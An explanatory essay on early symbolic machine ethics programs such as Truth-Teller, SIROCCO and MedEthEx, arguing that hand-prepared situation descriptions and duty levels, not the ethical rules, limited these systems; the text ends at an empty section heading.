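# The situation-description bottleneck in symbolic machine ethics systems

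## What an ethics engine needs to be told

Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines' behaviour toward people ethically acceptable. Computer ethics, by contrast, deals mostly with how people use machines. From the 1990s on, researchers wrote programs that judge actions, or choose between them, by explicit ethical rules or by comparison with stored cases. Such a program, an ethics engine for short, takes a description of a situation and returns a judgement or a choice, such as that an action is permissible or that one action is better than another. A research community formed around the idea in the mid-2000s, with a symposium in 2005 and a special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in 2006.

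Much of the debate about these programs is over whether a machine should be a utilitarian, follow Kant, weigh several duties against each other or reason from precedent. Their input has received less attention. To apply a rule such as "do not harm the patient" in a hospital ward, a program needs a statement that a certain action would harm a certain patient, and often how badly, in a format its programmers fixed beforehand. This statement is the situation description, and for almost all of the classic systems a person prepared it.

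### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

The usual vocabulary for ethical machines comes from a classification that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006 and explained for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009). The lowest category includes anything whose actions have ethical consequences, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The highest is full ethical agents, which have consciousness, intentionality and free will; Moor's prime example is normal adult humans. The two categories in between matter most to engineers. Designers build ethical considerations, usually about safety or security, into implicit ethical agents, such as a cockpit device that warns pilots when they are near the ground or a cash machine that pays out the right sum and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent can "identify and process ethical information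 about a variety of situations" and work out what to do, even when principles conflict.

The cockpit device needs very little information. An instrument measures the distance to the ground, and the alarm sounds when that distance falls below some threshold. The designers did any moral thinking beforehand and reduced it to a quantity that an instrument can measure. An explicit agent needs more information because its rules mention harm, consent or benefit, which no instrument measures.

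Moor's definition requires an explicit agent to identify ethical information as well as process it, and the first requirement is easy to overlook. He compared ethics with chess to answer the objection that a machine without consciousness cannot make ethical decisions. A chess program has no consciousness either, he pointed out, but it plays well if it receives adequate information about the game and processes it properly. Chess players can agree on a complete description of a position, which needs only the piece on each square and a few facts about earlier moves, but people often disagree about what information would be adequate for an ethical decision. Moor thought computers' lack of commonsense knowledge was probably the most serious objection to the whole project, since they work best in well-defined domains and not very well in open, unpredictable ones. He hoped a robot might still do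 well enough in a limited set of situations, such as distributing relief after a disaster.

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, who did much to establish the field, gave two reasons for wanting an explicit agent. A machine with a stated principle can justify what it does by citing the principle, which a machine that merely behaves well cannot do. A principle also offers a way to deal with situations the programmers never anticipated, but only if someone or something can describe those situations in the principle's terms.

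### From scene to description

Someone describes what is happening in a situation, the ethics engine applies its rule to that description, and an action may follow. With an adviser system such as MedEthEx, the Andersons' adviser for medical dilemmas, a person observes the situation, enters the description, reads the verdict and decides whether to act on it. An acting system must choose its own behaviour, so it needs the description while events are still unfolding.

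Describing a situation involves the separate tasks of detecting, selecting and grading. For example, a young woman on a crowded bus has a seat near the door, and an old man is standing next to her. Should she give him her seat?

Detecting means finding out the facts. The man grips the pole with both hands and keeps his weight off his left leg. The driver brakes hard at every stop. It is raining, the poster above the window advertises car insurance, and the woman has just finished a twelve-hour shift. A camera could pick up the rain and the poster, but a system would have to infer the bad leg from the man's posture and ask the woman to learn about her shift.

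Selecting means picking out the facts that count morally for or against an action, which the field calls morally relevant features. The leg and the braking count, but the poster does not. The rain counts only if the floor is wet. Decent people might disagree about whether the woman's tiredness counts.

Grading means rating how far an action satisfies or violates a duty. Many ethics engines use what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. Programmers can write the rating as a duty level, a whole number from, say, -2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Suppose two duties are at stake on the bus, preventing harm and respecting people's own wishes. Keeping the seat violates the duty to prevent harm at -1 if the man would merely be uncomfortable standing, and at -2 if he is likely to fall. Insisting that he sit down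 might violate the duty to respect his wishes at -1, because he hates being treated as frail.

A simple rule is to choose the action whose worst violation is milder. If keeping the seat is scored -2 and insisting is scored -1, the woman gets up, but if both are scored -1, the rule gives no answer. Whoever scored keeping the seat -2 instead of -1 therefore decided the outcome before the rule was applied.

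Detecting takes eyes, ears and a working knowledge of how people move and fall. Selecting and grading take moral judgement as well, so somebody with different moral views would do them differently given the same facts. In practice people mix these steps together; the woman, for example, looks at the man's leg because she already knows that falls matter.

### The Andersons' division of labour

In 2007 the Andersons limited their concern to the ethical decision itself, leaving aside how a machine would gather the information for the decision and fit it into its general behaviour. They argued that having all the information in the world, and every facility for using it, would not by itself make a machine behave ethically, and that this requires turning to ethics as a branch of philosophy. They also thought the ethical part was hard enough on its own, because even the experts have not completely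 codified it.

A similar division is much older than machine ethics. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) split intelligence into two parts: a representation of the world in a form from which the solution to a problem follows, and a mechanism that finds the solution and decides what to do. They judged that most work in artificial intelligence had so far gone into the mechanism, and they devoted their paper to representation. The Andersons, roughly speaking, did the opposite, taking the represented case as given and working on what to conclude from it.

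This is a reasonable way to start research, and the Andersons are right that information alone does not produce a decision, though neither does a principle alone. The difficulty is in what counts as information. A nurse with a thermometer can gather the input that a patient's temperature is 40 degrees, and here the line between information and ethics falls where the Andersons put it. But if the input is that an action violates the duty not to harm at level -1, somebody has already made an ethical judgment to fill in the form. Part of the hard work has then moved into the information-gathering that the Andersons left to others.

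### The utilitarian algorithm

One engine the Andersons described is simple enough to work through by hand. It implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the available one likely to produce the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure, counting everyone affected equally.

For each possible action the program needs to know who is affected. For each of those people it needs the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure (the Andersons suggested a scale from 2 to -2), its duration (in days, for example) and the probability that it will occur. The formula is

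Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over every person affected.

The program computes this total for every action and picks the action with the highest one.

In an invented case, a woman wants to cheer up her sister. She can take her away for a long weekend (action A) or give her a novel (action B). The sister will love the weekend away if she is well enough to travel. The trip will also leave their brother to spend a day minding a dog he dislikes.

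| Action | Person | Intensity | Days | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weekend away | Sister | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| A: weekend away | Brother | -1 | 1 | 0.9 | -0.9 |
| B: novel | Sister | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Action A comes to 2.1 and action B to 2.0, so the program recommends the weekend. Suppose the woman reconsiders her sister's health and lowers the first probability, p, from 0.5 to 0.4. The sister's product drops to 2.4 and the total for A to 1.5, so the program recommends the novel, even though the rule hasn't changed. The recommendation changes when p is about 0.48, where 6p - 0.9 = 2.0, and few people could say whether their sister's chance of being well on Friday is 47 or 49 per cent.

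The result is also sensitive to inputs other than the probability. With the original 0.5, if the brother's displeasure over the dog is -2 instead of -1, A falls to 1.2 and the novel scores higher. If the woman forgets to list her brother, A rises to 3.0, well above the novel. The theory limits what she has to describe, since only pleasure and displeasure count, but she must still decide who is affected and which actions are worth entering.

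The Andersons argued that a machine with the necessary data could follow this theory at least as well as a person, and perhaps better. People estimate when they should calculate, favour themselves and their friends, and overlook alternatives. An adviser program would do the calculation strictly and prompt its user to think of other actions and of everyone they affect. The Andersons acknowledged that getting the necessary data had been and would remain a challenge for artificial intelligence in general, but they held that this challenge could be separated from computing the right action.

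The prompts might help a forgetful user, but they seem less likely to correct for partiality. A woman who has fallen out with her brother can enter -1 where a fair observer would have entered -2, and the program will then correctly compute a total from her biased figure.

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, went further and argued that a machine of this sort, which receives a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and computes which action maximises utility, is only an implicit ethical agent. They compared it to a pocket calculator, which could be said to maximise the utility of correct arithmetic but is not an explicit ethical agent for that reason. A person who tries to apply utilitarian principles but always gets the sums wrong, however, may be an explicit utilitarian. In their view, the machine would still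 not be an explicit agent if it inferred the numbers itself but did so without autonomy.

Their own test judges the machine from outside. To pass, its behaviour must be predicted, at least in part, better by some theory of which actions are ethical than by any other known theory, and nobody must be able to guarantee that it will always choose an ethical action. The second condition has the strange result that an engine would fail if its makers could prove in advance that it would behave well. But the point about the table holds even if one rejects the test. Where the numbers already contain the ethics, the program has only done arithmetic, and a good part of the credit for explicit moral reasoning belongs to the person who filled in the table.

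### The frame problem and the symbol-grounding problem

Two older problems concern how any machine, ethical or otherwise, represents the world.

McCarthy and Hayes named the frame problem after running into it in what should have been a trivial logical proof that a person who looks up a telephone number and then dials it will get into conversation with the person at the other end. The proof failed because their premises covered what looking up a number achieves but did not imply that the caller still has a telephone afterwards, or that the other person is still at home. They could add such statements by hand, but with n actions and m changeable properties, a programmer might have to write m × n of them, which is a thousand for twenty actions and fifty properties. In the narrow sense, the frame problem is how to state in logic what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unchanged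 property. Logicians have since found methods that work, and *The Frame Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this technical version as "more-or-less solved".

Philosophers have also used the term "frame problem" more broadly, for the problem of finding what is relevant without checking everything. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, told a story about a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and has started on the next proof, when the bomb explodes. A third robot sorts the consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and it is still listing the ones to ignore when its time runs out. Dennett argued that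 more knowledge would not have saved them. A robot with the right probability for every effect of its actions would still have to find the one about the bomb among the rest. The broad and narrow senses are easily confused, and Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, complained that philosophers had come to apply the term to objections only superficially connected to one another.

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) asks how the symbols in a program could mean anything without a person to interpret them. A program manipulates symbols by their shape alone. People can read a symbol as standing for a horse, but that reading, like our reading of the words in a book, is "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Harnad compared the program's position to that of someone who has to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every unknown word leads only to other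 unknown words. The standard reply was that meaning comes from connecting the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad thought that people who expected to do this by attaching a few peripheral devices had badly underestimated how hard it is to pick out the objects and events that the symbols refer to. He proposed a hybrid system in which feature detectors, many of them learned and perhaps built as neural networks, would distinguish horses, for example, from everything else in the sensory input. Elementary symbols would name these categories, and the system would combine them to form further symbols.

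### The question of the laboratory

Most ethics engines built from the 1990s to the 2010s never left the laboratory. One possible explanation is that their rules were inadequate, since moral philosophers disagree and no principle that anyone could program was good enough to release. Another is that the rules worked tolerably on cases people had prepared, but nobody knew how to prepare cases without people. If the rules were at fault, the engines should have given bad or hotly disputed verdicts even on good input. If the problem was describing the cases, the engines should have performed acceptably while a person supplied the input and stalled where that person had to step away. Both explanations could be partly right, and there are other possible causes, such as liability. Judging which explains more requires knowing, for each system, what the input was, who supplied it, how much moral judgement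 it already contained, and what anyone tested.

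## Cases transcribed by hand: Truth-Teller and SIROCCO

In the 1990s, Bruce McLaren and Kevin Ashley of the University of Pittsburgh built two adviser systems that reason about ethical problems from cases. Truth-Teller compares pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. SIROCCO takes a new problem in engineering ethics and looks for relevant past cases and passages of the professional code.

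The approach comes from casuistry, which medical ethicists had recently revived. Casuistry settles a moral problem by comparing it with cases whose answers seem clear. McLaren and Ashley (1995), in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER*, drew on a procedure by the ethicist Carson Strong. A person following it names the principles and duties that apply, lists the possible actions and works out which morally relevant features vary between cases of this type. For each action, the person then finds a clear case in which it would be justified, and asks which of these cases the present one most resembles. Truth-Teller automates only the kind of comparison needed in the last step. Much of the earlier work is selection, which people do before giving the program its cases.

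### A lawyer's dilemma in prose and in code

McLaren and Ashley published one of their cases both as a story and in coded form, so readers can see what the coder added. In it, Victor, a young lawyer with his own practice, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complicated transaction the client needs.

To enter the case, a coder has to identify the truth teller, the person who would hear the truth and anyone else the decision affects. The coder picks the relationships between these people, such as family member, customer or attorney, from a list of about 80, then enters the possible actions and attaches reasons to each. The reasons come from a hierarchy that McLaren and Ashley based on the philosopher Sissela Bok's book *Lying*. The hierarchy's four top headings are fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm. In coded form, Victor's case has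 two actions and six reasons.

| Reason | Action it supports | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwill that may pay off later | Telling | Victor |
| Avoiding some unknown future harm | Telling | The client |
| A consumer's right to information | Telling | The client |
| The right to know of a professional's inexperience | Telling | The client |
| Financial gain | Silence | Victor |
| Professional status | Silence | Victor |

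The story states none of the six reasons and does not mention money, reputation, rights or harm. The coder supplied the reasons, which is easy to miss because anyone who has hired a lawyer could do the same. Whoever wrote the story had already done most of the detecting, and the coder's work was selecting. Some of the coder's choices could have been different. Another coder might have treated the client's two rights to information as one reason.

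Whoever transcribes a case also chooses which actions to list. The coding scheme allows an alternative to telling or not telling, and McLaren and Ashley gave an example from another case, in which Rick knows that his father is having an affair and could talk to him before deciding whether to tell his mother. Victor's case lists no such alternative. He could presumably ask an experienced colleague to check his work, but the program's output cannot include this option because nobody entered it.

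Truth-Teller has no duty levels, but it roughly grades each reason by how critical the consequences are, whether the reason is altruistic and whether an ethical principle backs it. It also considers how much trust and duty the relationship involves. For the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience, the program infers most of this from what the coder entered. The reason is altruistic because the client benefits, and trust and duty are high because a lawyer is advising a client. The program rates the criticality as average because the story mentions no critical consequences. That default is reasonable for an invented story, but in a real law office, critical consequences might be missing from the description only because nobody had asked what the transaction was for.

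### How the program compares two cases

McLaren and Ashley's worked example compares Victor's case with that of Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team. Halfway through the season, Terry discovers that his star player, Sammie, is three months over the age limit, and he must decide whether to ignore it.

The program first aligns the two cases by matching their reasons. Victor's client has a right to disclosure, and the other teams in Terry's case have a claim to a game played by the rules. These reasons differ, but both fall under fairness in the hierarchy, so the program counts them as an abstract match. Terry's wish to set the children an example of honesty has no counterpart in Victor's case, so the program marks it as a difference.

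It then qualifies the matches by determining which side has the stronger reason. A reason is stronger than its counterpart if it is more critical, or if it does better on at least one of trust, duty, altruism and principle and no worse on any of the others. Both fairness reasons are altruistic and principled, with average criticality. But Victor's involves high trust and duty, while Terry's relationship with the players on other teams involves only average levels of both, so Victor's reason is stronger.

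The program then selects the points worth making, which McLaren and Ashley called marshaling, and turns them into English. The resulting text gives reasons on both sides. Victor has the stronger basis for telling the truth because of the trust between lawyer and client. Terry, however, would be setting an example to children, and his team would probably gain little if he kept quiet. His motives for honesty are also wholly principled and unselfish, whereas Victor may be after goodwill. The program does not choose between these arguments or recommend what either man should do.

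The case for Victor in this text rests only on the high trust and duty between him and his client. If the coder had entered a relationship with average trust and duty, the two fairness reasons would have tied and Victor would have lost that point. His selfish motive for honesty counts against him only because someone listed future goodwill among his reasons. Changing either entry would change the comparison, even with the same comparison rules.

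In a second comparison, Josh meets a man he recognises from the newspaper as a murderer, who asks him where his ex-wife Judy lives. Truth-Teller reports that the consequences of Josh's decision are a matter of life and death, that this makes the dilemmas difficult to compare, and that Victor's reasons are far less critical. It does not weigh the two cases against each other. The response is sensible and shows that the program does more than count shared reasons, but it depends on a description in which Judy's life is at stake. A reader infers the danger from the fact that the man killed two of his three ex-wives, but the program needs the danger to be coded as a reason.

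### What the ethicists graded

Five professional ethicists graded Truth-Teller's output. In the first experiment they read twenty of the program's comparisons, each of a randomly chosen pair of cases, mixed with two written by people, a graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor. The graders knew that the set included both kinds, but not which were which or how many there were of each. They marked each text from 1 to 10, as they would mark undergraduates' short answers, and were supposed to ignore clumsy prose unless it damaged the substance. In the second experiment they gave a single set of marks to five further comparisons, each comparing Victor's case with a different one.

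| Texts graded | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty by the program, random pairs | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Two by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Five by the program, all involving Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

One of the human texts got the highest average on every measure. Two of the program's texts beat the other human text on every measure, which encouraged McLaren and Ashley, although that human text averaged only about 7.4, 6.6 and 6.8. They concluded that the program's comparisons are mostly reasonable but not as good as people's. They thought the graders gave higher marks in the second experiment at least partly because seeing the same case compared with several others helped them better understand the program's task.

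The study was small, as its designers acknowledged. Two texts are too few to represent human performance, and no human wrote a comparison of the same pair of cases as the program. Strong, whose procedure had inspired the work, was one of the five graders, so the panel was not entirely independent of the project.

A larger problem in working out what held ethics engines back is that the marks do not separate the coder's work from the program's. When a grader thought a comparison missed something, the program might have passed over a reason, or the coder might never have entered it. The coder also deserved much of the credit when a grader liked a text for mentioning that Victor's client had a right to know. McLaren and Ashley did not have a second person code the same stories, so their results cannot show how much a different coder would have changed the output.

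In their written comments, several of the expert graders complained that the program never asked "what if" and treated its assumptions as fixed. A human adviser would want to know whether Victor had time to learn the procedure, or whether the client had already asked about his experience. McLaren and Ashley replied that this would take a richer description, with a more elaborate representation of reasons, actions and actors. The graders also disliked some of the abstract matches. One questioned the link between professional status and financial gain under the heading of producing benefit, which is a complaint about the hierarchy built into the program. The graders therefore found fault with both the description and the engine, but they accepted much of what the engine did with the cases it was given.

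### SIROCCO and the engineers' case file

SIROCCO deals with a different weakness of ethical rules, their abstractness. A professional code may require engineers to put public safety first without specifying whether an engineer who suspects a fault outside her own field must report it. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) argues that it is difficult, if not impossible, to define such principles intensionally, that is, by stating general conditions from which a program could deduce whether a principle applies. The alternative is to define a principle extensionally, by the instances that experts have placed under it. When an ethics board cites a principle and identifies the facts that make it relevant, it links the abstract rule to those facts, and after enough decisions these links give the rule a usable meaning. McLaren called this operationalizing the principle.

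The instances came from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), an American body whose Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on cases. The subjects listed in NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* include gifts and commissions, credit for engineering work, confidential information and conflicts of interest. In *Assessing Relevance with Extensionally Defined Principles and Cases*, McLaren and Ashley (2000) reported forming their hypothesis about principles after studying hundreds of professional ethics opinions. Such a case file needs upkeep. NSPE warns that changes in the code or the law may have invalidated its opinions from before 1980, which it keeps only for historical purposes.

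Before SIROCCO can use one of the Board's opinions, a person has to pick out the facts from the published account and rewrite them in chronological order in a restricted formal language. The language has to be simple enough for a program to compare cases, while still covering the kinds of trouble engineers get into. McLaren and Ashley also built a web tool for entering cases, partly to keep the transcriptions consistent, because two careful people can easily describe the same events in different terms, and SIROCCO would then fail to match them.

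An invented case, in a simplified notation, shows what the transcriber has to do. Lee, a civil engineer, is designing a car park for a town. Her brother-in-law owns a firm that sells drainage pipe. She compares four suppliers, finds that his pipe is the cheapest that meets the standard, and specifies it in her plans. A councillor later hears about the family connection and complains.

| | Fact | Time |
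|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lee's relative owns the pipe firm | Before 2, and continuing |
| 2 | The town hires Lee to design a car park | Start of the case |
| 3 | Lee compares products from several suppliers | After 2 |
| 4 | Lee specifies the pipe firm's product | After 3 |
| 5 | Lee does not tell the town about her relative | From 2 until after 4 |
| 6 | The town learns of the relationship | After 4 |

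The fifth fact matters most, but the story does not state it. The transcriber inferred it from the councillor's surprise. Lee also didn't tell the town many other things, such as her shoe size, but nobody would write those down. To list this omission, the transcriber must already think that an engineer should disclose family interests to a client, which is roughly the principle SIROCCO is supposed to find.

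The other rows involve less obvious decisions. The transcription omits that the pipe was the cheapest to meet the standard, which Lee would surely regard as her main defence. "Brother-in-law" has become "relative", because a restricted vocabulary can't have an entry for every family tie. A transcriber who thought of him mainly as a supplier might have chosen a business relationship instead. The order of events is also partly a guess, since it is unclear from the story whether the brother-in-law was already in the pipe business when the town hired Lee.

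SIROCCO retrieves cases by matching the facts of the new case against those of its stored cases. Suppose that in one stored case an engineer recommended a product from a company in which he secretly held shares, and the Board cited a provision on conflicts of interest because he both recommended the product and hid his shares. Lee's facts 4 and 5 match the facts to which the Board tied that provision, so SIROCCO has grounds for suggesting it, even though the older case may otherwise look nothing like Lee's, with its car park and family firm. If the transcriber leaves out fact 5, SIROCCO can match only one of the two facts.

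McLaren tested the value of the links between principles and facts by comparing SIROCCO with a version that did not use them. The full version was better at predicting which principles and past cases were relevant to a new problem. It also outperformed a full-text retrieval program, which searches documents by their words.

The version without the links still used transcribed cases, so the first comparison measures only what the links add once a person has prepared the input. The full-text program needed no transcription, so SIROCCO's lead over it reflects both the Board's reasoning and the work of rewriting each case by hand. The comparison cannot separate the two effects.

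Even the full-text program had easier input than a machine in an actual engineering office would have. The transcriber starts from the Board's account of the facts. People who know what matters in engineering ethics wrote that account, and they had already left out irrelevant details such as the weather and the carpet.

### Why McLaren left the decision to people

Truth-Teller lays out arguments for both sides, and SIROCCO supplies material for engineers and students to use in their own analysis, but neither program issues a verdict. McLaren also planned to build an intelligent ethics tutor based on one of the programs. Such a tutor would defeat its purpose if it made the decision for the student.

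He gave broader reasons for caution in *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* (2011), which opens by asking how machines might support people in ethical reasoning or even replace them. First-order logic is of little help because abstract principles do not lend themselves to formal deduction. Philosophers have not agreed on a theory, and every candidate is hard to program without "simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation". People's moral beliefs are also varied, poorly understood and often tied to religion.

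The philosophers disagree about the content of the rules, but the trouble with deduction has more to do with description, because a phrase such as "conflict of interest" is too abstract to apply directly to the facts of Lee's car park. SIROCCO uses the Board's past decisions to help connect the two, but only after a person has put the facts into its language. An engineer with a new problem would have to transcribe it first, and by the time she had written "does not tell the town about her relative", she might already have recognized the ethical problem and need little more advice.

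### What hand description is worth

Neither evaluation tested the effect of having a machine describe the cases instead of a person while everything else stayed the same. The nearest experiment comes from law, where Ashley worked before he turned to ethics. His earlier program HYPO analysed a new dispute, retrieved relevant past cases, ranked them by how closely they fitted, and generated arguments and rebuttals for both sides.

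Programs in this tradition describe a dispute by its factors, typical patterns of fact that strengthen one side's claim. When a company accuses a former employee of stealing a trade secret, the company's case is stronger if the employee had signed a confidentiality agreement and weaker if the company had shown the secret to outsiders. Factors play the same role as morally relevant features in an ethics engine, and for a long time people identified them by reading the cases.

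Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus built two programs so that either a person or a program could read the case. IBP (Issue-Based Prediction) receives a list of factors and predicts which side will win. It breaks the claim into issues, such as whether the information was really a secret and whether the defendant obtained it improperly, and determines which side the factors favour on each. Where the factors conflict, it consults past cases with the same factors. SMILE is meant to identify the factors from a written description of the facts, using classifiers trained on examples that people had marked. In *Progress in Textual Case-Based Reasoning*, Brüninghaus and Ashley (2006) set out to predict the outcome of legal cases directly from text.

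With factors coded by people, IBP predicted about nine in ten outcomes correctly. With factors from SMILE, it still had some success but was much less accurate. The prediction method was the same both times, so the lost accuracy came from the case descriptions, not from the predictor's legal knowledge.

The direction of this result probably carries over to ethics, but there is no reason to expect a gap of the same size. Trade secret law has a fairly settled list of relevant factors, drawn from statutes and judgments, and a court's decision provides an answer to check against. Most of ethics has neither a settled list nor decisions to check against. Engineering ethics comes closest, since the Board's opinions can serve as the judgments, but no court has ruled on whether Victor should speak up. A program might therefore have more trouble finding morally relevant features than legal factors,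 and its makers might have more trouble noticing its mistakes.

SMILE's task was also easier than that of a system that has to act, because SMILE started from a written account of the facts. However, its classifiers date from the 2000s, and today's language models read prose far better. The experiment is therefore good evidence that description was a bottleneck then, but much weaker evidence of how serious a bottleneck it is now.

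### Language models as transcribers

A recent project in SIROCCO's domain uses a language model to transcribe cases. Christopher Rauch, at Drexel University, introduced ProEthica, which combines language models with the NSPE code and the Board's precedents. According to *ProEthica* (2026), the model extracts nine types of component from a case's text: roles, principles, obligations, states, resources, actions, events, capabilities and constraints. A formal vocabulary limits what it may extract, and people review changes to the vocabulary.

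The list covers more than the events in a case. SIROCCO's transcriber wrote down what happened, and the program suggested principles. ProEthica's model includes the principles and obligations in the description, so the model does much of the selecting.

*Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics* uses 119 of the Board's cases to test whether the system can find the precedents the Board cited. Methods that used the extracted components found these precedents at 3 to 8 times the rate of random choice. They also did better than embedding whole sections of text, which means turning each section into a list of numbers and looking for sections with similar lists.

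A multiple of chance is hard to interpret without knowing the chance rate. If a system offered ten of the 118 other cases for each new one, random choice would find about 8 per cent of the cited precedents, and 3 to 8 times that would be between a quarter and two thirds. The lead over plain text is more useful, since it suggests that a structured description still helps retrieval when no person writes it. But the comparison was with other automatic methods, so it does not measure how much a careful human transcriber would have added. The experiment with IBP and SMILE did measure this for law.

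A decided case also includes the Board's ethical analysis. A model given both the facts and the analysis may find a principle in the text because the Board has already named it there. An engineer with a new problem has no such analysis and probably lacks some of the facts.

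## Duty levels supplied by users and physicians: MedEthEx and EthEl

Unlike McLaren's programs, which left the decision to people, MedEthEx gives a verdict. This adviser system for health workers needs six whole numbers as input, whereas SIROCCO needed a transcribed case. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes how MedEthEx learned an ethical principle from a handful of judged cases. The Andersons then built the principle into EthEl, a system that reminds patients to take their medicine, and demonstrated it on a small robot in 2010.

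### The dilemma and its profile

MedEthEx handles a single type of dilemma. A health worker has recommended a treatment, and a competent adult patient has refused it. She cannot force the treatment on him, so she must either accept his refusal as final or try again to change his mind. He may suffer harm she could have prevented if she accepts it, but trying again may intrude on a choice that is his to make.

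The duties come from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, and three of the book's four principles apply to this dilemma. Nonmaleficence is the duty not to harm the patient, which here includes not letting preventable harm happen. Beneficence is the duty to promote his welfare, and respect for autonomy is the duty to let him make his own decisions. The program doesn't use the fourth principle, justice.

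Each of the two actions gets a level for each of the three duties, and these six numbers make up the profile of the case. For nonmaleficence, -2 means the action will probably lead to severe preventable harm, -1 means it will probably lead to some preventable harm, and 0 means no effect either way. +1 and +2 mean the action will probably prevent some harm or severe harm, respectively. The beneficence levels work in much the same way for the patient's quality of life. Autonomy has only three levels. Trying again always scores -1. Accepting scores +2 if the health worker believes the patient's decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if she believes it isn't.

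The two actions always have opposite scores for harm and for benefit, so if accepting the refusal scores -2, trying again scores +2. A case therefore depends on how much harm is at stake (none, some or severe), how much benefit (none, some or great) and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases.

The mirroring implicitly assumes that the patient will give in, because trying again prevents harm only in that case. In one training case, a man refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, yet trying again still scores +2 for preventing harm. The score reflects the benefit of the antibiotic rather than the chance that another conversation would change his mind. A doctor who took the level's definition literally might enter a lower number.

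### Learning from four cases

Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of the 18 cases. The levels in the table are for nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Accept | Try again | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life; religious beliefs | -2, -2, +2 | +2, +2, -1 | Accept |
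| 2. A medicine that would only ease some symptoms of a virus; false rumours that it is unsafe | 0, -1, +1 | 0, +1, -1 | Accept |
| 3. Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months; he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | -1, -1, +1 | +1, +1, -1 | Try again |
| 4. Simple surgery to remove a large growth on his face; his doctor thinks he is depressed | 0, -2, +1 | 0, +2, -1 | Try again |

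The correct answers were based on a discussion of similar cases by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and on the judgement of the project's ethicist. Anderson and Anderson wrote in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that they believed bioethicists agreed on these answers. During training, an ethicist enters the duty levels as well as the answer, so the program never has to read the stories.

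The learning method was inductive logic programming, which derives logical rules from examples marked true or false. The program had to learn when one action "supersedes" another, meaning that it is ethically preferable. Each training case provided one true example, and swapping its two actions provided a false one. The program began with the hypothesis that every action supersedes every other, which covers all the examples, true and false. It then added and tightened conditions until its rule covered the four true examples and none of the false ones.

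The rule uses the differences between duty levels, which the program finds by subtracting the second action's levels from the first's. According to the learned principle, the first action is preferable if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The difference for autonomy is 3 or more.
- The difference for nonmaleficence is at least -1, for beneficence at least -3 and for autonomy at least -1.
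- The difference for nonmaleficence is at least 1 and for autonomy at least -2.
- The difference for beneficence is at least 3 and for autonomy at least -2.

Under the principle, a health worker should accept every fully autonomous refusal, which covers nine of the 18 cases. She should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any preventable harm or deprive the patient of a great benefit. The results for these other nine cases are as follows.

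| Refusal not fully autonomous | No benefit at stake | Some benefit | Great benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm at stake | Accept | Accept | Try again |
| Some harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |
| Severe harm | Try again | Try again | Try again |

The program gave the correct answer in all 14 cases not used to train it. Anderson and Anderson thought the principle was implicit in ethicists' existing beliefs but that nobody had stated it before. They also pointed out that the principle supports Ross's view that harming someone is worse than failing to help, since any harm justifies a second attempt, while a loss of benefit justifies one only if it is great.

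Twelve of the program's 14 correct answers follow from the training cases by common sense, so the perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, she should surely accept one when less is at stake, and this alone settles eight cases. Similar reasoning settles four more. The program had to go beyond its examples in only two cases, where the refusal is not fully autonomous and there is harm at stake but no benefit. It got both right, and the team deserves credit for choosing four examples from which so many answers follow.

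### A test that began with the profile

For each of the 14 cases, the test compared the program's verdict on a profile with the ethicists' verdict on the same profile. Because both verdicts took the profile as given, the test could have exposed errors in the principle but not in the profiles.

The profile of the man who refuses chemotherapy includes -1 for harm, because he will die sooner, and -1 for lost benefit, because he will miss a somewhat longer life. These are arguably the same few months counted twice. Another ethicist might say that the cancer is what harms him and that chemotherapy only offers a benefit, and so enter 0 for harm. His profile would then match that of the man who has a virus and has heard a rumour. The program would recommend accepting his refusal, with no sign of a mistake in its output.

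Anderson and Anderson had a partial answer to this problem. They argued that if two cases have the same profile but ethicists recommend different actions, the description must be missing a morally relevant feature or need finer levels. They later built a program called GenEth around this idea. The check helps find gaps in the vocabulary, but it requires an ethicist who has already judged both cases. A doctor who consults MedEthEx doesn't know the correct answer, so if she enters the wrong level, the program has nothing to compare her entry with.

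### What the user has to judge

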